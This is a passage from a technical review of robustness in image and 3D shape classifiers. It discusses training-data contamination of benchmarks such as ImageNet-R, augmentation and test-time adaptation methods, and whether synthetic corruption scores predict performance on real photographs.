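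Mayilvahanan and colleagues see no sign that training on more natural images would close the accuracy gap. On most of the cleaned rendition tests, a model trained on natural images had about 0.4 times the accuracy of one trained on a random sample, and this ratio stayed stable from 4 million images to 57 million. They also cite Fang and colleagues' finding that the architecture and the training objective matter little. This is reasonable support for that fourteen-fold range of sizes, but it doesn't guarantee that the ratio holds at 400 million images, which is another factor of seven. A direct test would be to train on a much larger set of photographs, which the same classifiers could extract from a larger web collection.

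The team tested only one boundary, between photographs and renditions. It did not control which objects appear in LAION-Natural and LAION-Rendition. It also did not study the effect of ambiguous images, though it expects those that mix both styles to help a good deal.

The study leaves open whether a model must train on drawings of lighthouses to recognize them, or whether drawings of other things are enough. Two later papers have designs suited to this question. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) trains some versions of CLIP without a given style and others with that style for only some classes, then tests them all on the same images of the remaining classes. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) keeps only real test images combining concepts that never occur together in the training data.

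### Does it matter, if the model works?

For sorting a museum's scanned paintings, it hardly matters whether CLIP learned to label paintings from photographs or from other paintings, as long as it labels them correctly. Domain contamination doesn't make an ImageNet-R score false, and a model that has seen many paintings is a sensible choice for this task.

If a model's training data already contained the shift, a high score may not show how well the model handles unfamiliar kinds of images. Radford and colleagues tested CLIP on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and found almost no similar images in its training data. CLIP got 88% of the digits right, while logistic regression on the raw pixels, one of the simplest methods in machine learning, got 92.5%. They concluded that CLIP does little to solve the problem of brittle generalisation and instead relies on a training set so varied that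 most test data will be familiar. Anyone who took CLIP's 88.9% on ImageNet-R as proof of general robustness would have expected it to do much better on the digits.

Other results are consistent with this. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP was more robust than standard models on natural shifts but generally not on the benchmark's other tests. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and found that its accuracy dropped on datasets that differ more from ImageNet. It argues for testing such models on harder data, because training on web data has probably exposed them to most existing test domains.

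### When the developer doesn't disclose the training data

For many strong models, an outsider can't search the training set. The following steps can still narrow down what a score on ImageNet-R means.

1. Read what the developer says about sources and filters. A filter that removed drawings would be relevant evidence. A search for duplicates covers only copies, and different searches aren't comparable. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* lists overlaps of under 1% for the Instagram set, 1% to 5% for LAION-400M and up to 21.5% for CLIP, each found with a different method on a different group of test sets.
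2. If there is no such filter, assume that the model has seen paintings, cartoons and toys in quantity. ImageNet-R then measures skill on a familiar kind of image.
3. Use an open web collection as a stand-in for the hidden one. Find each test image's closest match in LAION-400M and plot accuracy against similarity. For a CLIP model trained on that collection, accuracy on sketches rose from 35% for those without a close match to 69% for those with a near-copy. A steep rise is a warning sign, but it isn't proof, because images that are common online may also be easier.
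4. Collect or commission new renditions made after the model's release. These can't be copies of anything in its training data, although their style will still be familiar.
5. Test a kind of image that is rare on the web, as MNIST's digits were, and search the open collection to confirm that it is rare. Train a simple classifier on the same task for comparison, since a low score by itself might only mean that the task is hard.
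6. Compare the result with models whose training data is known. The 2024 team announced the release of its CLIP models, so an evaluator can run the versions trained with and without renditions on the same new images.

The test result is enough to claim that a model labels 96% of these renditions correctly, but claiming that it generalises to styles it has never seen requires knowledge of the training data, or at least good results on the fifth step.

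### The same question for 3D models

The best scores on ModelNet40-C come from models pre-trained on large collections of 3D shapes, and both kinds of contamination could affect these scores. ModelNet40 appeared in 2015, so copies of its test objects could easily have entered later collections. A model that had already seen a clean chair from the test set would have an advantage on all 75 damaged copies of it. Damaged or one-sided shapes in the pre-training data would be domain contamination, because the model would already have seen similar corruptions.

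Duplicate objects in 3D collections are a practical problem. *LocateAnyMesh* (2026) describes a model that finds a given 3D shape in a photograph. Its developers trained it partly on Objaverse, a large public collection of 3D models, and held out some objects for testing. They compared the objects' learned representations instead of their ID numbers and found duplicates between the training and test objects in all three of their simulated test suites. They warn that this check may have missed others. The check flagged no duplicates in their tests on real photographs.

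Some test sets come straight from a likely training source. Objaverse-LVIS, which Tamjidi and colleagues use as one of their tests of generalisation, is a subset of Objaverse, so a score on it is evidence about new objects only if the pre-training left that subset out. *Revisiting Triplet Contrastive Learning for 3D Shape Understanding* (2026) also found many wrong labels in Objaverse-LVIS, and kept about 7,700 of its 46,000 objects after checking them all by hand. A model trained on objects with the same wrong labels may score higher by repeating the mistakes.

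The pattern of errors on ModelNet40-C is weak evidence of whether the training data already contained the shift. At the highest severity, the zero-shot Uni3D-Large loses 7.8 percentage points of accuracy to rotation and 8.6 to stray background points. The six networks that Sun and colleagues trained on ModelNet40 alone lost an average of 19.5 and 40.6, even though their figures include the milder severities. Uni3D-Large's large mixed pre-training collection may therefore have included many tilted and cluttered shapes, though the model's different design could also explain the smaller losses. Uni3D-Large's accuracy on the simulated LiDAR scans is 22.9%, which gives no sign that pre-training included many such scans.

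If the shape collection is public, an evaluator can check for copies by comparing each of the 2,468 test objects with its nearest neighbours in the collection. The comparison should use the shapes themselves, since the duplicates in Objaverse had different IDs. It is then enough to report the ModelNet40-C error with and without the objects that have a near-copy.

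## Trying to make a model more robust

A developer whose classifier fails on drawings, fog or incomplete scans will usually look for a better network first, then retrain on altered copies of the training data, and only then let the model adapt while it is in use. A larger network makes every prediction slower, while retraining takes a lot of computation but happens once. Adapting during use adds computation to every prediction and can make a working model worse.

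A model trained on captioned web images is the strongest choice for renditions, because its training data already includes millions of drawings. The other methods matter most to developers who have to train their own classifier.

### A larger or better-trained network

Larger networks do better on both image tests. When Hendrycks and colleagues replaced ResNet-50 (25.5 million parameters) with ResNet-152 (60 million), the error on ImageNet-R fell from 63.9% to 58.7% and the mCE fell from 76.7 to 69.3. In a different codebase, their networks with 50, 152 and 500 layers had mCEs of 80.6, 74.0 and 68.5, so roughly tripling the depth lowered the mCE by about six points each time. A 50-layer network trained with AugMix had about the same mCE as the 500-layer network.

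Extra labelled photographs help with corruptions far more than with renditions. Pre-training ResNet-50 on ImageNet-21K lowered the mCE to 65.8 but the ImageNet-R error only to 62.8%. Self-attention modules, which let distant parts of an image influence one another, also help more with corruptions than with renditions. Adding SE modules to ResNet-50 lowered the mCE to 68.2, but adding them to ResNet-152 raised the ImageNet-R error from 58.7% to 60.0%.

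### Training on altered photographs

Data augmentation leaves the network's size alone, so predictions cost no more than before. The methods differ in how they alter the photographs.

AugMix sends copies of a photograph down several short chains of simple operations, such as shifting the picture, posterising it (reducing the number of colour levels) or solarising it (inverting the bright pixels). It then averages the results and blends the average with the original:

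$$x_{\text{aug}}=m\,x+(1-m)\sum_i w_i\,C_i(x)$$

Here *C*ᵢ is one chain, the random weights *w*ᵢ add up to 1, and *m*, also random, sets how much of the original remains. A long run of harsh operations could ruin a picture, but the blend usually keeps an object such as a lighthouse recognisable while changing its colours and texture.

DeepAugment passes each photograph through an image-to-image network while altering the network's weights and the signals between its layers. It may set some of the weights to zero, reverse their sign or transpose them, and it changes the signals in similar ways. The output shows the same scene with strange colours, smears and textures. Hendrycks and colleagues used two such networks, CAE, which compresses images, and EDSR, which enlarges them. Each produced one distorted copy of ImageNet, and the team trained on both copies and the clean photographs, which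 tripled the number of training images.

Style transfer, the technique from the texture-bias experiments, repaints each photograph in the style of a painting. For comparison, the table also includes speckle noise, a simpler augmentation that multiplies every pixel by a random factor close to 1.

| Training of ResNet-50 | ImageNet error | ImageNet-R error | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.9% | 63.9% | 76.7 |
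| Speckle noise | 24.2% | 62.1% | 68.3 |
| Style transfer | 25.4% | 58.5% | 69.3 |
| AugMix | 22.5% | 58.9% | 65.3 |
| DeepAugment | 23.3% | 57.8% | 60.4 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 24.2% | 53.2% | 53.6 |

AugMix is the easiest to recommend as a starting point because it improves all three scores. Style transfer does about as well on renditions but raises the error on ordinary photographs by 1.5 points. Combining DeepAugment and AugMix lowered the ImageNet-R error by 10.7 points, close to the sum of their separate gains (6.1 and 5.0), so the two seem to correct mostly different mistakes. Even with both, the network gets more than half of the renditions wrong.

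DeepAugment's main inconvenience is having to generate and store the distorted copies. Hendrycks and colleagues also tried Noise2Net, which uses a small untrained network and draws new random weights for every training batch. Training with it gave an ImageNet-R error of 57.6%, about the same as DeepAugment, so the distorting network apparently doesn't need to be trained. Combining Noise2Net with CAE and EDSR lowered the error to 56.0%.

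The team summarised its results in a chart that it called highly simplified. This version covers four of the tests.

| Remedy | ImageNet-C | Naturally blurry photographs | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger models | helps | helps | helps | helps |
| Self-attention | helps | helps | no clear help | helps |
| Data augmentation | helps | helps | helps | no clear help |
| Pre-training | helps | helps | no clear help | helps |

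The pre-training result on ImageNet-R comes from a network pre-trained on ImageNet-21K. A network pre-trained on Instagram images did far better on renditions, but it had probably seen some during pre-training. On ImageNet-A's difficult photographs, DeepAugment with AugMix raised ResNet-50's accuracy only from 2.2% to 3.9%, while pre-training on ImageNet-21K raised it to 11.4%. A developer worried about drawings should therefore focus on augmentation, and one worried about hard but ordinary photographs should add training data. None of the four remedies clearly helped on a clothing test built by the team that made ImageNet-R.

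### Mixing point clouds

Point clouds have no colours to posterise, so the popular recipes for 3D data mix two training shapes into one. PointCutMix-R takes a random subset of points from each shape and puts both subsets in the same space:

$$x_{\text{aug}}=\lambda\odot x_a\;\oplus\;(1-\lambda)\odot x_b\qquad\qquad y_{\text{aug}}=\lambda\,y_a+(1-\lambda)\,y_b$$

The symbol ⊙ means taking that share of the points at random, and ⊕ means merging the two sets. Sun and colleagues set λ to 0.5, so mixing a chair with a lamp gives 512 points from each, and the network should output "half chair, half lamp". Each object's points act as clutter around the other.

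PointMixup moves points instead of swapping them:

$$x_{\text{aug}}=\lambda\,x_a+(1-\lambda)\,\zeta(x_a,x_b)$$

The function ζ pairs each point of the chair with a point of the lamp so that the paths between them are short. When λ is 0.5, every point moves halfway along its path, which gives a smooth blend of the two shapes.

RSMix combines a compact piece of one shape with a piece of the other, keeping both pieces rigid and separate. PointCutMix-K also swaps whole clusters of neighbouring points, but doesn't guarantee this. The table gives the error on ModelNet40-C, averaged over the six networks that Sun and colleagues tested.

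| Training | All 15 corruptions | Density | Noise | Transformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.1% | 33.7% | 26.2% | 18.4% |
| PointCutMix-R | 18.7% | 28.5% | 12.7% | 14.8% |
| PointCutMix-K | 19.6% | 27.6% | 16.3% | 14.9% |
| PointMixup | 21.0% | 30.6% | 18.2% | 14.1% |
| RSMix | 20.5% | 26.8% | 17.3% | 17.4% |

PointCutMix-R did best on noise, PointMixup on transformations and RSMix on density. Sun and colleagues attribute this to each recipe's resemblance to the corruption. The two overlapping subsets in PointCutMix-R look like noise to each other, the halfway shape in PointMixup looks like a smooth deformation, and the isolated pieces in RSMix look like a cloud with parts missing. Resemblance fits the ranking of recipes on each type of corruption, but it is only a partial guide to where a recipe will help, because every recipe reduced errors most on noise. PointMixup, for example,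 cut the noise error by 8.0 points but the transformation error by only 4.3.

The training recipes made little difference on clean shapes, where the average error was 7.4% with ordinary training and 7.8% with PointCutMix-R. On corrupted shapes, PointNet++ had the lowest error after ordinary training, but with PointCutMix-R the transformer PCT did best, with an error of 16.3% compared with 19.1% for PointNet++. Anyone choosing a network should compare the candidates with the training recipe they intend to use.

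Sun and colleagues also tried adversarial training, with seven attack steps for each example. It lowered PCT's error to 18.4%, a smaller improvement than PointCutMix-R's. The method worked on only three of the six networks, because the attack needs gradients that the other three designs block.

### Adjusting the model to the data it meets

Test-time adaptation needs neither labels nor the original training data. It uses the information that the test inputs carry about how the data has changed.

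The simplest kind uses the batch-normalisation layers that many networks contain. Such a layer standardises each feature *z* with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, then applies a learned scale γ and a learned shift β:

$$z'=\gamma\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta$$

Normally, the mean μ and standard deviation σ used in batch normalisation come from the training data. Stray points or fog shift the features, so the stored values no longer centre them properly. Adaptation recomputes μ and σ from the current batch of test inputs and changes nothing else.

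TENT recomputes μ and σ as well, and also adjusts γ and β by gradient descent so that the model becomes more certain of its answers. It measures uncertainty by the entropy of the predicted probabilities *p*:

$$H(p)=-\sum_c p_c\log p_c$$

Suppose the model gives a foggy picture 60% for "lighthouse" and 40% for "castle". The entropy is 0.67, and at 90% and 10% it would be 0.33, so TENT pushes the model towards the second answer. This helps if the picture does show a lighthouse. (Sun and colleagues describe the quantity as cross-entropy, which normally requires a label. TENT has none.)

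| Network | No remedy | New μ and σ | TENT | PointCutMix-R | PointCutMix-R and TENT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 28.3% | 25.9% | 27.3% | 21.8% | 18.5% |
| PointNet++ | 23.6% | 16.9% | 16.7% | 19.1% | 14.5% |
| DGCNN | 25.9% | 21.1% | 20.9% | 17.3% | 14.8% |
| RSCNN | 26.2% | 20.0% | 19.4% | 17.9% | 15.4% |
| PCT | 25.5% | 19.5% | 18.0% | 16.3% | 13.9% |
| SimpleView | 27.2% | 19.8% | 16.9% | 19.7% | 15.5% |
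| Average | 26.1% | 20.5% | 19.9% | 18.7% | 15.4% |

Most of TENT's gain on ModelNet40-C comes from the new μ and σ, which lower the average error by 5.6 points. The gradient steps lower it by only 0.6 points more, and they make PointNet worse.

Sun and colleagues conclude that adaptation is less effective overall than augmentation. Their averages only partly support this, since TENT's average error of 19.9% is lower than those of PointMixup and RSMix but higher than those of the two versions of PointCutMix. TENT did better than any of the augmentations on some of the hardest corruptions. It lowered the average error from 55.0% to 47.6% on occlusion, from 71.6% to 54.1% on LiDAR and from 26.9% to 19.8% on rotation.

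The two remedies work well together, and PCT reached 13.9% with both. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 16.3% PCT reached with PointCutMix-R alone, or with any other score from a fixed model, because the adapted network had already processed the unlabelled test data.

### What adaptation assumes

Recomputing μ and σ makes sense only if the batch contains enough examples and they share the same kind of damage. A warehouse scanner that always scans objects from one side meets this condition. A phone app that receives one scan each from 30 users may not, because the new values would then average over 30 different kinds of damage. TENT also requires the model's confident predictions to be mostly right, because otherwise it will reinforce the wrong ones.

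Small batches hurt even recent methods. *MAMVI* reports that its method's accuracy on ScanObjectNN-C, the set of damaged real scans, fell from 49.8% to 46.2% as the batch shrank from 32 shapes to 8. The accuracy of an earlier method, SVWA, fell from 47.5% to 35.8%.

TENT, which adapts a model by minimising the entropy of its predictions, can reinforce the model's wrong answers. In *Bridging CLIP with DINO*, Kim, Hwang and Cho (2026) applied TENT to CLIP on ImageNet-C at severity 5. Accuracy on Gaussian noise fell from 11.1% to 5.2%, although the average over all 15 corruptions rose slightly, from 24.5% to 25.2%. Many of the wrong answers had a confidence above 0.95, and entropy minimisation can only make the model more confident in those. On CIFAR-10-C, the adapted model put about a quarter of the images in one of the ten classes.

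The average gain may be small partly because CLIP's transformer uses layer normalisation, which computes μ and σ separately for each input. This leaves no stored values for TENT to refresh, and refreshing them was its main source of improvement on point clouds.

Errors also accumulate over time. Most experiments reset the model before each new corruption, which a deployed system can't do unless something detects the change. Kim, Hwang and Cho also ran the 15 corruptions one after another without resets. The accuracy of BATCLIP, which adjusts the normalisation layers of both of CLIP's encoders, fell from 30.1% with resets to 18.4% without them. CLIP without adaptation scored 24.5%.

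Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found an even sharper collapse when they compared more than 20 methods in *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*. One of these methods, TPT, tunes the caption for one image at a time and normally resets after each image. When they let the changes build up instead, accuracy dropped below 10% within 2,000 images and ended near 3%. They suggest resetting periodically, or keeping a memory of earlier images without changing the weights.

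The order of the classes also matters. Benchmarks usually shuffle their images, but a wildlife camera may photograph the same herd of zebras for an hour. When Huang and colleagues grouped images by class, most of the methods they tested scored close to plain CLIP and did worse as the grouping became stronger. But StatA and MOON, two methods designed for such streams, improved because they use the fact that neighbouring images probably share a label.

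An adaptation method that improves accuracy on one dataset can lower it on another. The MAMVI paper reports that TENT raised a point-cloud transformer's accuracy from 54.1% to 63.7% on ModelNet40-C but lowered it from 61.4% to 61.0% on ShapeNet-C, which has the same corruptions. SHOT, a related method, lowered accuracy on ShapeNet-C to 22.8%. It makes sense to compare the model with and without adaptation on a labelled sample from the intended use before switching adaptation on.

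### Adapting CLIP and its 3D counterparts

Methods for CLIP can also change the captions, keep a memory of earlier test images, or combine several views of the current image. Huang and colleagues ran them all in one codebase with the same CLIP model, ViT-B/16. The table gives their accuracy, and the natural-shift column is the average over ImageNetV2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R.

| Method | What it uses or changes | Natural shifts | ImageNet-C |
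|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP alone | nothing | 57.2% | 25.5% |
| TPT | the wording of the caption, in learned form | 59.9% | 25.6% |
| TPS | a small shift to each class's caption vector | 63.0% | 27.4% |
| TDA | a memory of confident earlier images | 58.5% | 27.9% |
| ZERO | a vote among altered views of the image | 60.9% | 23.0% |
| TENT | normalisation layers | 57.6% | 26.9% |
| DeYO | normalisation layers, with selected images | 57.9% | 35.0% |

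No method leads on both kinds of shift. TPS did best of these on natural shifts, raising ImageNet-R accuracy from 74.0% to 79.3%. DeYO hardly helped there but gained 9.5 points on ImageNet-C. Huang and colleagues explain that noise and blur change low-level image statistics, which normalisation layers control. A cartoon changes the picture in ways that rescaling features can't undo.

More computation improved accuracy only slightly. Increasing TPT's updates from 1 to 20 per image raised accuracy on one test from 52.0% to 56.1% but took 15 times as long. A single update gave about the same improvement when TPT used more altered views of the image and discarded the uncertain ones. TPT took 0.35 seconds per image, while most methods without gradient updates took 0.10 to 0.15. DiffTPT, which creates its extra views with an image generator, took 21 seconds per image, or nearly 44 hours for the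 7,500 images of ImageNet-A.

Kim, Hwang and Cho's own method, CDIM, tries to stop the self-reinforcing errors described above. It averages CLIP's scores with those of DINOv2, a model trained without text, and replaces TENT's objective with this one:

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i\in G}H(p_i)-H(\bar p)$$

*G* is the batch without its least certain 5%, and *p̄* is the average prediction over the whole batch. The first term makes individual predictions more decisive. The second spreads predictions across the classes, which keeps the model from putting every image in the same class. On ImageNet-C at severity 5, with batches of 64 and a reset before each corruption, CDIM reached 36.9% accuracy, compared with 32.1% for the best earlier method tested. The new objective alone raised TENT's accuracy from 25.2% to 33.8%, so the second model contributed less than the change of objective.

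The spreading term assumes that the classes are about equally common. This holds for ImageNet-C, which has 50 images per class at each setting, but not for the wildlife camera, so CDIM's advantage may be smaller in practice. In the same paper, the larger ViT-L/14 version of CLIP scored 39.6% without adaptation, more than the smaller model scored with CDIM.

TENT helps the large 3D models that match shapes with captions as little as it helps CLIP. Tamjidi and colleagues tested it on ModelNet40-C with Uni3D-Large, and accuracy at severity 5 rose only from 59.2% to 59.5%. On background points it fell from 70.2% to 65.3%. Their own method, Uni-Adapter, raised accuracy far more without changing the weights. It keeps several cluster centres for each class, built from the test shapes seen so far, because a class such as "airplane" contains several distinct types. It scores a new shape by combining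 the shape's similarity to the caption with its similarity to these centres. To limit the damage from wrong guesses, it also relabels a centre when the centres most like it belong to another class.

MAMVI hides different parts of each point cloud, averages the model's predictions over 12 partial views, and updates the model once using all of them, in batches of 32. This raised the accuracy of a smaller transformer, Point-MAE, from 54.1% to 74.8% on ModelNet40-C. SVWA was slightly more accurate (75.0%) but processed 9 shapes per second, compared with 77 for MAMVI. Accuracy was 69.2% even with both parts of MAMVI's training objective switched off, presumably because predictions were still averaged over the views. If so, about three quarters of the gain came without changing the model's weights, which agrees with what Huang and colleagues found for CLIP.

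Memory-based methods start with nothing stored, and they slow down as the number of classes grows. In *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that such methods needed more than 1,000 images from a set of pet photographs to overtake plain CLIP. Their alternative, PTA, keeps one running average of image features per class and gives confident images more weight. On ImageNet's 1,000 classes, PTA ran at 92% of CLIP's speed, compared with 50% for TDA. Its average accuracy over ten other image sets was 69.4%, compared with 68.0% for TDA and 65.6% for CLIP.

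### Telling a general gain from a narrow one

A model's average error can fall because it handles corruptions better in general or because it handles one kind better. The scores for individual corruptions often show which. Training ResNet-50 on speckle noise lowered its mCE by 8.4 points, but about 72% of that improvement came from the three noise corruptions. It made no difference on fog, brightness or zoom blur. AugMix's improvement was spread much more evenly, with about a quarter of it coming from noise, which makes up a fifth of the corruptions. DeepAugment with AugMix lowered the corruption error on all 15 corruptions, by between 5 points (brightness) and 39 points (impulse noise).

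Even an improvement on all 15 corruptions could come from training on images altered in similar ways. DeepAugment follows the rules, since none of its operations is an ImageNet-C corruption. But its enlarging network, used alone, cut the corruption error for pixelation from 77 to 46, more than for any other corruption. Images processed by the damaged network may well look pixelated, which could explain the drop, but Hendrycks and colleagues didn't test this.

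The 2021 paper *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* measured the similarity between augmentations and corruptions by their distance in a network's internal representation. It found that models generally did better on corruptions close to their training augmentations. Its ten dissimilar corruptions provide a practical check. AugMix kept far more of its advantage on them than Patch Gaussian did.

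For point clouds, the experiment by Chowdhury and colleagues with ten architectures bears on the same question. Their penalty on changes to the network's internal representation *z* enters the training objective like this:

$$\mathcal{L}=\ell\big(f(x),y\big)+0.5\sum_{k}\Big(1-\cos\big(z(x),\,z(T_k(x))\big)\Big)$$

Here ℓ is the ordinary classification loss, and *T*ₖ rotates the shape, adds noise to it or hides part of it. The average gain on ModelNet40-C was only 1.9 points, and about 85% of it came from the LiDAR (+13.4 points) and occlusion (+10.5) corruptions.

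The paper concludes that accuracy on a corruption improves only if the corruption resembles something in the training and the model did badly on it beforehand. Accuracy didn't improve noticeably on background points, which the networks did badly on but which resembled nothing in the training, or on cutout, which resembled something in the training but on which the networks already scored 88.1%. Accuracy on impulse noise did improve, which is harder to explain. The paper classes impulse noise as unlike the training and as leaving little room for improvement, although the networks got 30% of those shapes wrong. It could just as well be classed as similar to the Gaussian noise in the training, and the improvement would then fit the rule.

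Chowdhury and colleagues also report that the gains on occlusion and LiDAR hardly varied with severity. The five severity levels for these two corruptions are different viewpoints, so the result shows that the gains hold across viewpoints but gives little evidence about stronger or weaker damage.

To find out what produced the gains, the team trained on the same altered copies without the penalty. Accuracy on LiDAR and occlusion improved as before, but accuracy on rotation, shear and one of the deformations fell by 5 to 6 points, compared with at most 1.3 points with the penalty. The improvement therefore came from the altered copies, and the penalty limited the losses elsewhere. A paper that credits a new training objective with better robustness should include this kind of control.

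A narrow gain can still be worth pursuing. The developer of a warehouse scanner that sees only one side of each object needs improvement on the occlusion and LiDAR corruptions, and the 1.9-point average greatly understates the value of that improvement.

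## Judging whether a benchmark score predicts performance in use

Two teams gave conflicting answers in 2020 on whether a classifier that improves on ImageNet-C will also make fewer mistakes on the photographs it receives in use. Taori and colleagues found that robustness to simulated damage hardly predicted robustness on new photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues called their results a "resounding validation" of synthetic benchmarks.

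### Corruption scores and new photographs

For the models in their collection that had extra training data or an intervention meant to make them robust, Taori and colleagues calculated effective robustness, which is accuracy on shifted data beyond what ordinary accuracy predicts. They did this for an average of many image corruptions and for the new photographs of ImageNetV2. The correlation between the two was 0.24, so corruption robustness accounted for about 6% of the variation in effective robustness on ImageNetV2. For robustness to adversarial attacks, the correlation was −0.05.

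There was little variation to predict on ImageNetV2, where nearly all models lie close to the trend line. The largest improvement that the team credits to extra data is a drop in accuracy of 7.5 points instead of 8.6, and noise can easily hide a difference that small. ImageNetV2 is also an unlikely place to find the benefits of corruption robustness. Its photographs are of the same general kind as ImageNet's, so a model that classifies foggy images well has no obvious reason to do better on it.

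The size of the ImageNetV2 shift is disputed. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a later analysis that corrected for statistical biases in how the dataset was built and estimated that accuracy drops by 3.6 points, not 11 to 14.

The low correlation is therefore good evidence that a good ImageNet-C score doesn't guarantee robustness in general, but weak evidence about whether simulated fog predicts real fog. Taori and colleagues write that single corruptions may predict more than the average does, and they found that results on brightness and Gaussian blur correlated with results on the new-photograph tests better than most corruptions did. But no single corruption was a consistent predictor across all their natural shifts, and models trained on brightness changes or Gaussian blur improved little on new photographs.

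### Real blurry photographs

Hendrycks and colleagues compared each network's error on real blurry photographs with its average error on ImageNet-C's four simulated blurs. They collected 1,000 photographs from 100 classes by searching Flickr for ImageNet class names together with the word "blurry", and named the set Real Blurry Images.

| Network | Error, simulated blur | Error, real blur | Gain, simulated | Gain, real |
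|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 65% | 58.7% | | |
| with speckle noise | 62% | 56.9% | 3 | 1.8 |
| with self-attention modules | 62% | 56.5% | 3 | 2.2 |
| with style transfer | 61% | 56.7% | 4 | 2.0 |
| pre-trained on ImageNet-21K | 59% | 54.8% | 6 | 3.9 |
| ResNet-152 | 58% | 54.3% | 7 | 4.4 |
| with DeepAugment | 55% | 54.2% | 10 | 4.5 |
| with AugMix | 54% | 54.4% | 11 | 4.3 |
| with DeepAugment and AugMix | 45% | 51.7% | 20 | 7.0 |
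| adversarially trained | 74% | 71.6% | −9 | −12.9 |

The networks ranked almost the same on real blur as on simulated blur. Every method that lowered the error on simulated blur also lowered it on real blur, and the only networks that changed places were within a point of each other on the real photographs. With 1,000 images, chance can move a score by about 3 points either way, so it could explain those swaps.

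DeepAugment with AugMix cut the error by 20 points on simulated blur but by only 7.0 on real blur. The larger network and the extra labelled photographs kept more than 60% of their simulated-blur gains on real blur, while AugMix and DeepAugment, alone or together, kept 35% to 45%. AugMix beats ResNet-152 by 4 points on simulated blur but ties with it on real blur. Perhaps the augmented training images resemble the simulated blurs in some way that real blur does not, but the table isn't enough to tell.

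Still, the remaining 7 points are a solid result for Hendrycks and colleagues. The network with both augmentations is slightly less accurate on ordinary photographs than the plain ResNet-50, so accuracy on ordinary photographs can't explain its lead. Taori and colleagues had rarely seen an intervention help on a natural shift, as this one did.

The experiment covers only blur, which accounts for four of ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions. The published table also does not report the error on sharp photographs of the same 100 classes, so readers cannot tell how much of the 58.7% the blur caused.

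### Real snow, fog and darkness

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to weather in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* They studied semantic segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel of a picture, for example as road, car or sky. All the models were trained on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs taken in Germany and neighbouring countries in ordinary weather. The study covered 26 combinations of design and backbone (the part of the network that extracts features), from the 2015 UNet to recent designs such as Mask2Former and InternImage.

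For the real test, the team used ACDC, a set of photographs of similar streets at night and in rain, snow and fog. For the synthetic test, they ran the 15 ImageNet-C programs on Cityscapes validation photographs, at severity 3 only. The score was mean intersection over union. For each class, this is the number of pixels in both the predicted and true regions divided by the number in at least one of them, and the mean is taken over the classes. The table gives the correlation between the two scores across models.

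| Simulated corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy overall, and that researchers don't need to photograph real bad weather. The results for individual conditions in their table are less encouraging. Accuracy on simulated fog is a poor predictor of which model will do best in real fog, and accuracy on simulated frost, made by laying a picture of frost over the photograph, predicted it better. The brightness corruption was a weak predictor for night, which is unsurprising because it makes photographs lighter.

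These correlations are rough estimates because they come from about 26 models. The true value for frost, measured at 0.349, could be anywhere from zero to about 0.65, and the range is wider still because models that share a backbone aren't independent. The frost result may therefore be partly chance. The snow result is more reliable, because even the low end of its range is about 0.7.

The overall correlation of 0.759 and the 0.24 that Taori and colleagues found measure different things, so they don't conflict. Agnihotri and colleagues correlated raw scores, so a model that is better at segmentation in general does well on both tests and raises the correlation. Taori and colleagues first removed the effect of ordinary accuracy. The raw correlation is useful for choosing among off-the-shelf models, because general quality matters in use too. To find out whether a robustness method works, a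 reader needs the corrected correlation, which the segmentation study doesn't give.

The same group again reports a strong correlation in *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a larger study of segmentation and object detection. This isn't independent confirmation, because the team and the kind of comparison are the same.

### Why a correlation doesn't give the error on site

A correlation measures whether models keep their order and relative spacing, but it is unaffected by differences in level or scale. If every model's real error were exactly 20 points above its simulated error, the correlation would be 1, but using the simulated error as a forecast would underestimate the real error by 20 points every time.

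In the blur results, the correlation between simulated and real error is 0.94 across nine networks, excluding the adversarially trained one, which is far worse than the rest on both tests. Yet the best-fitting line has a slope of only 0.32, so a 10-point gain on simulated blur goes with a gain of about 3 points on real blur. The simulation also overstated the plain ResNet-50's error (65% against 58.7%) and understated that of the network with both augmentations (45% against 51.7%).

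The error on site also depends on how often each condition occurs there. If *w*ₖ is the share of images in condition *k* and *E*ₖ the error in that condition, then

$$E_{\text{site}}=\sum_k w_k\,E_k$$

Suppose a classifier gets 8% of clear pictures wrong, 40% of foggy ones and 70% of those taken in fog at night. On a headland where 80% of the pictures are clear, 15% foggy and 5% foggy and dark, its error is 15.9%. On a headland with shares of 50%, 40% and 10%, it is 27%. The classifier is the same and so is its benchmark score. (These numbers are invented. The real *E*ₖ have to come from photographs like those on site.)

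The strength of a corruption also matters. *CNS-Bench* (2025) tested classifiers at seven levels of ImageNet-C's contrast corruption and found that their ranking could change from level to level. An average over the levels does not show these changes, so the model at the top of the ImageNet-C table may not be the best one for a site with mild haze.

### Places and viewpoints that neither benchmark covers

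ImageNet-R changes the style of a picture and ImageNet-C corrupts it, but neither tests whether a classifier still works on photographs from another country. Hendrycks and colleagues built StreetView StoreFronts from Google's street photographs to test this. An object detector cropped the shop fronts from the photographs, and the classifier had to choose among 20 types of business, such as bakery, bank or pharmacy. The 200,000 training images came from one camera system in the United States, Mexico and Canada in 2019. Each shifted test set changed only the year, the camera or the country.

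| Training of ResNet-50 | Ordinary error | Older camera | 2017 | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.2% | 28.6% | 27.7% | 56.7% |
| Speckle noise | 28.5% | 29.5% | 29.2% | 57.4% |
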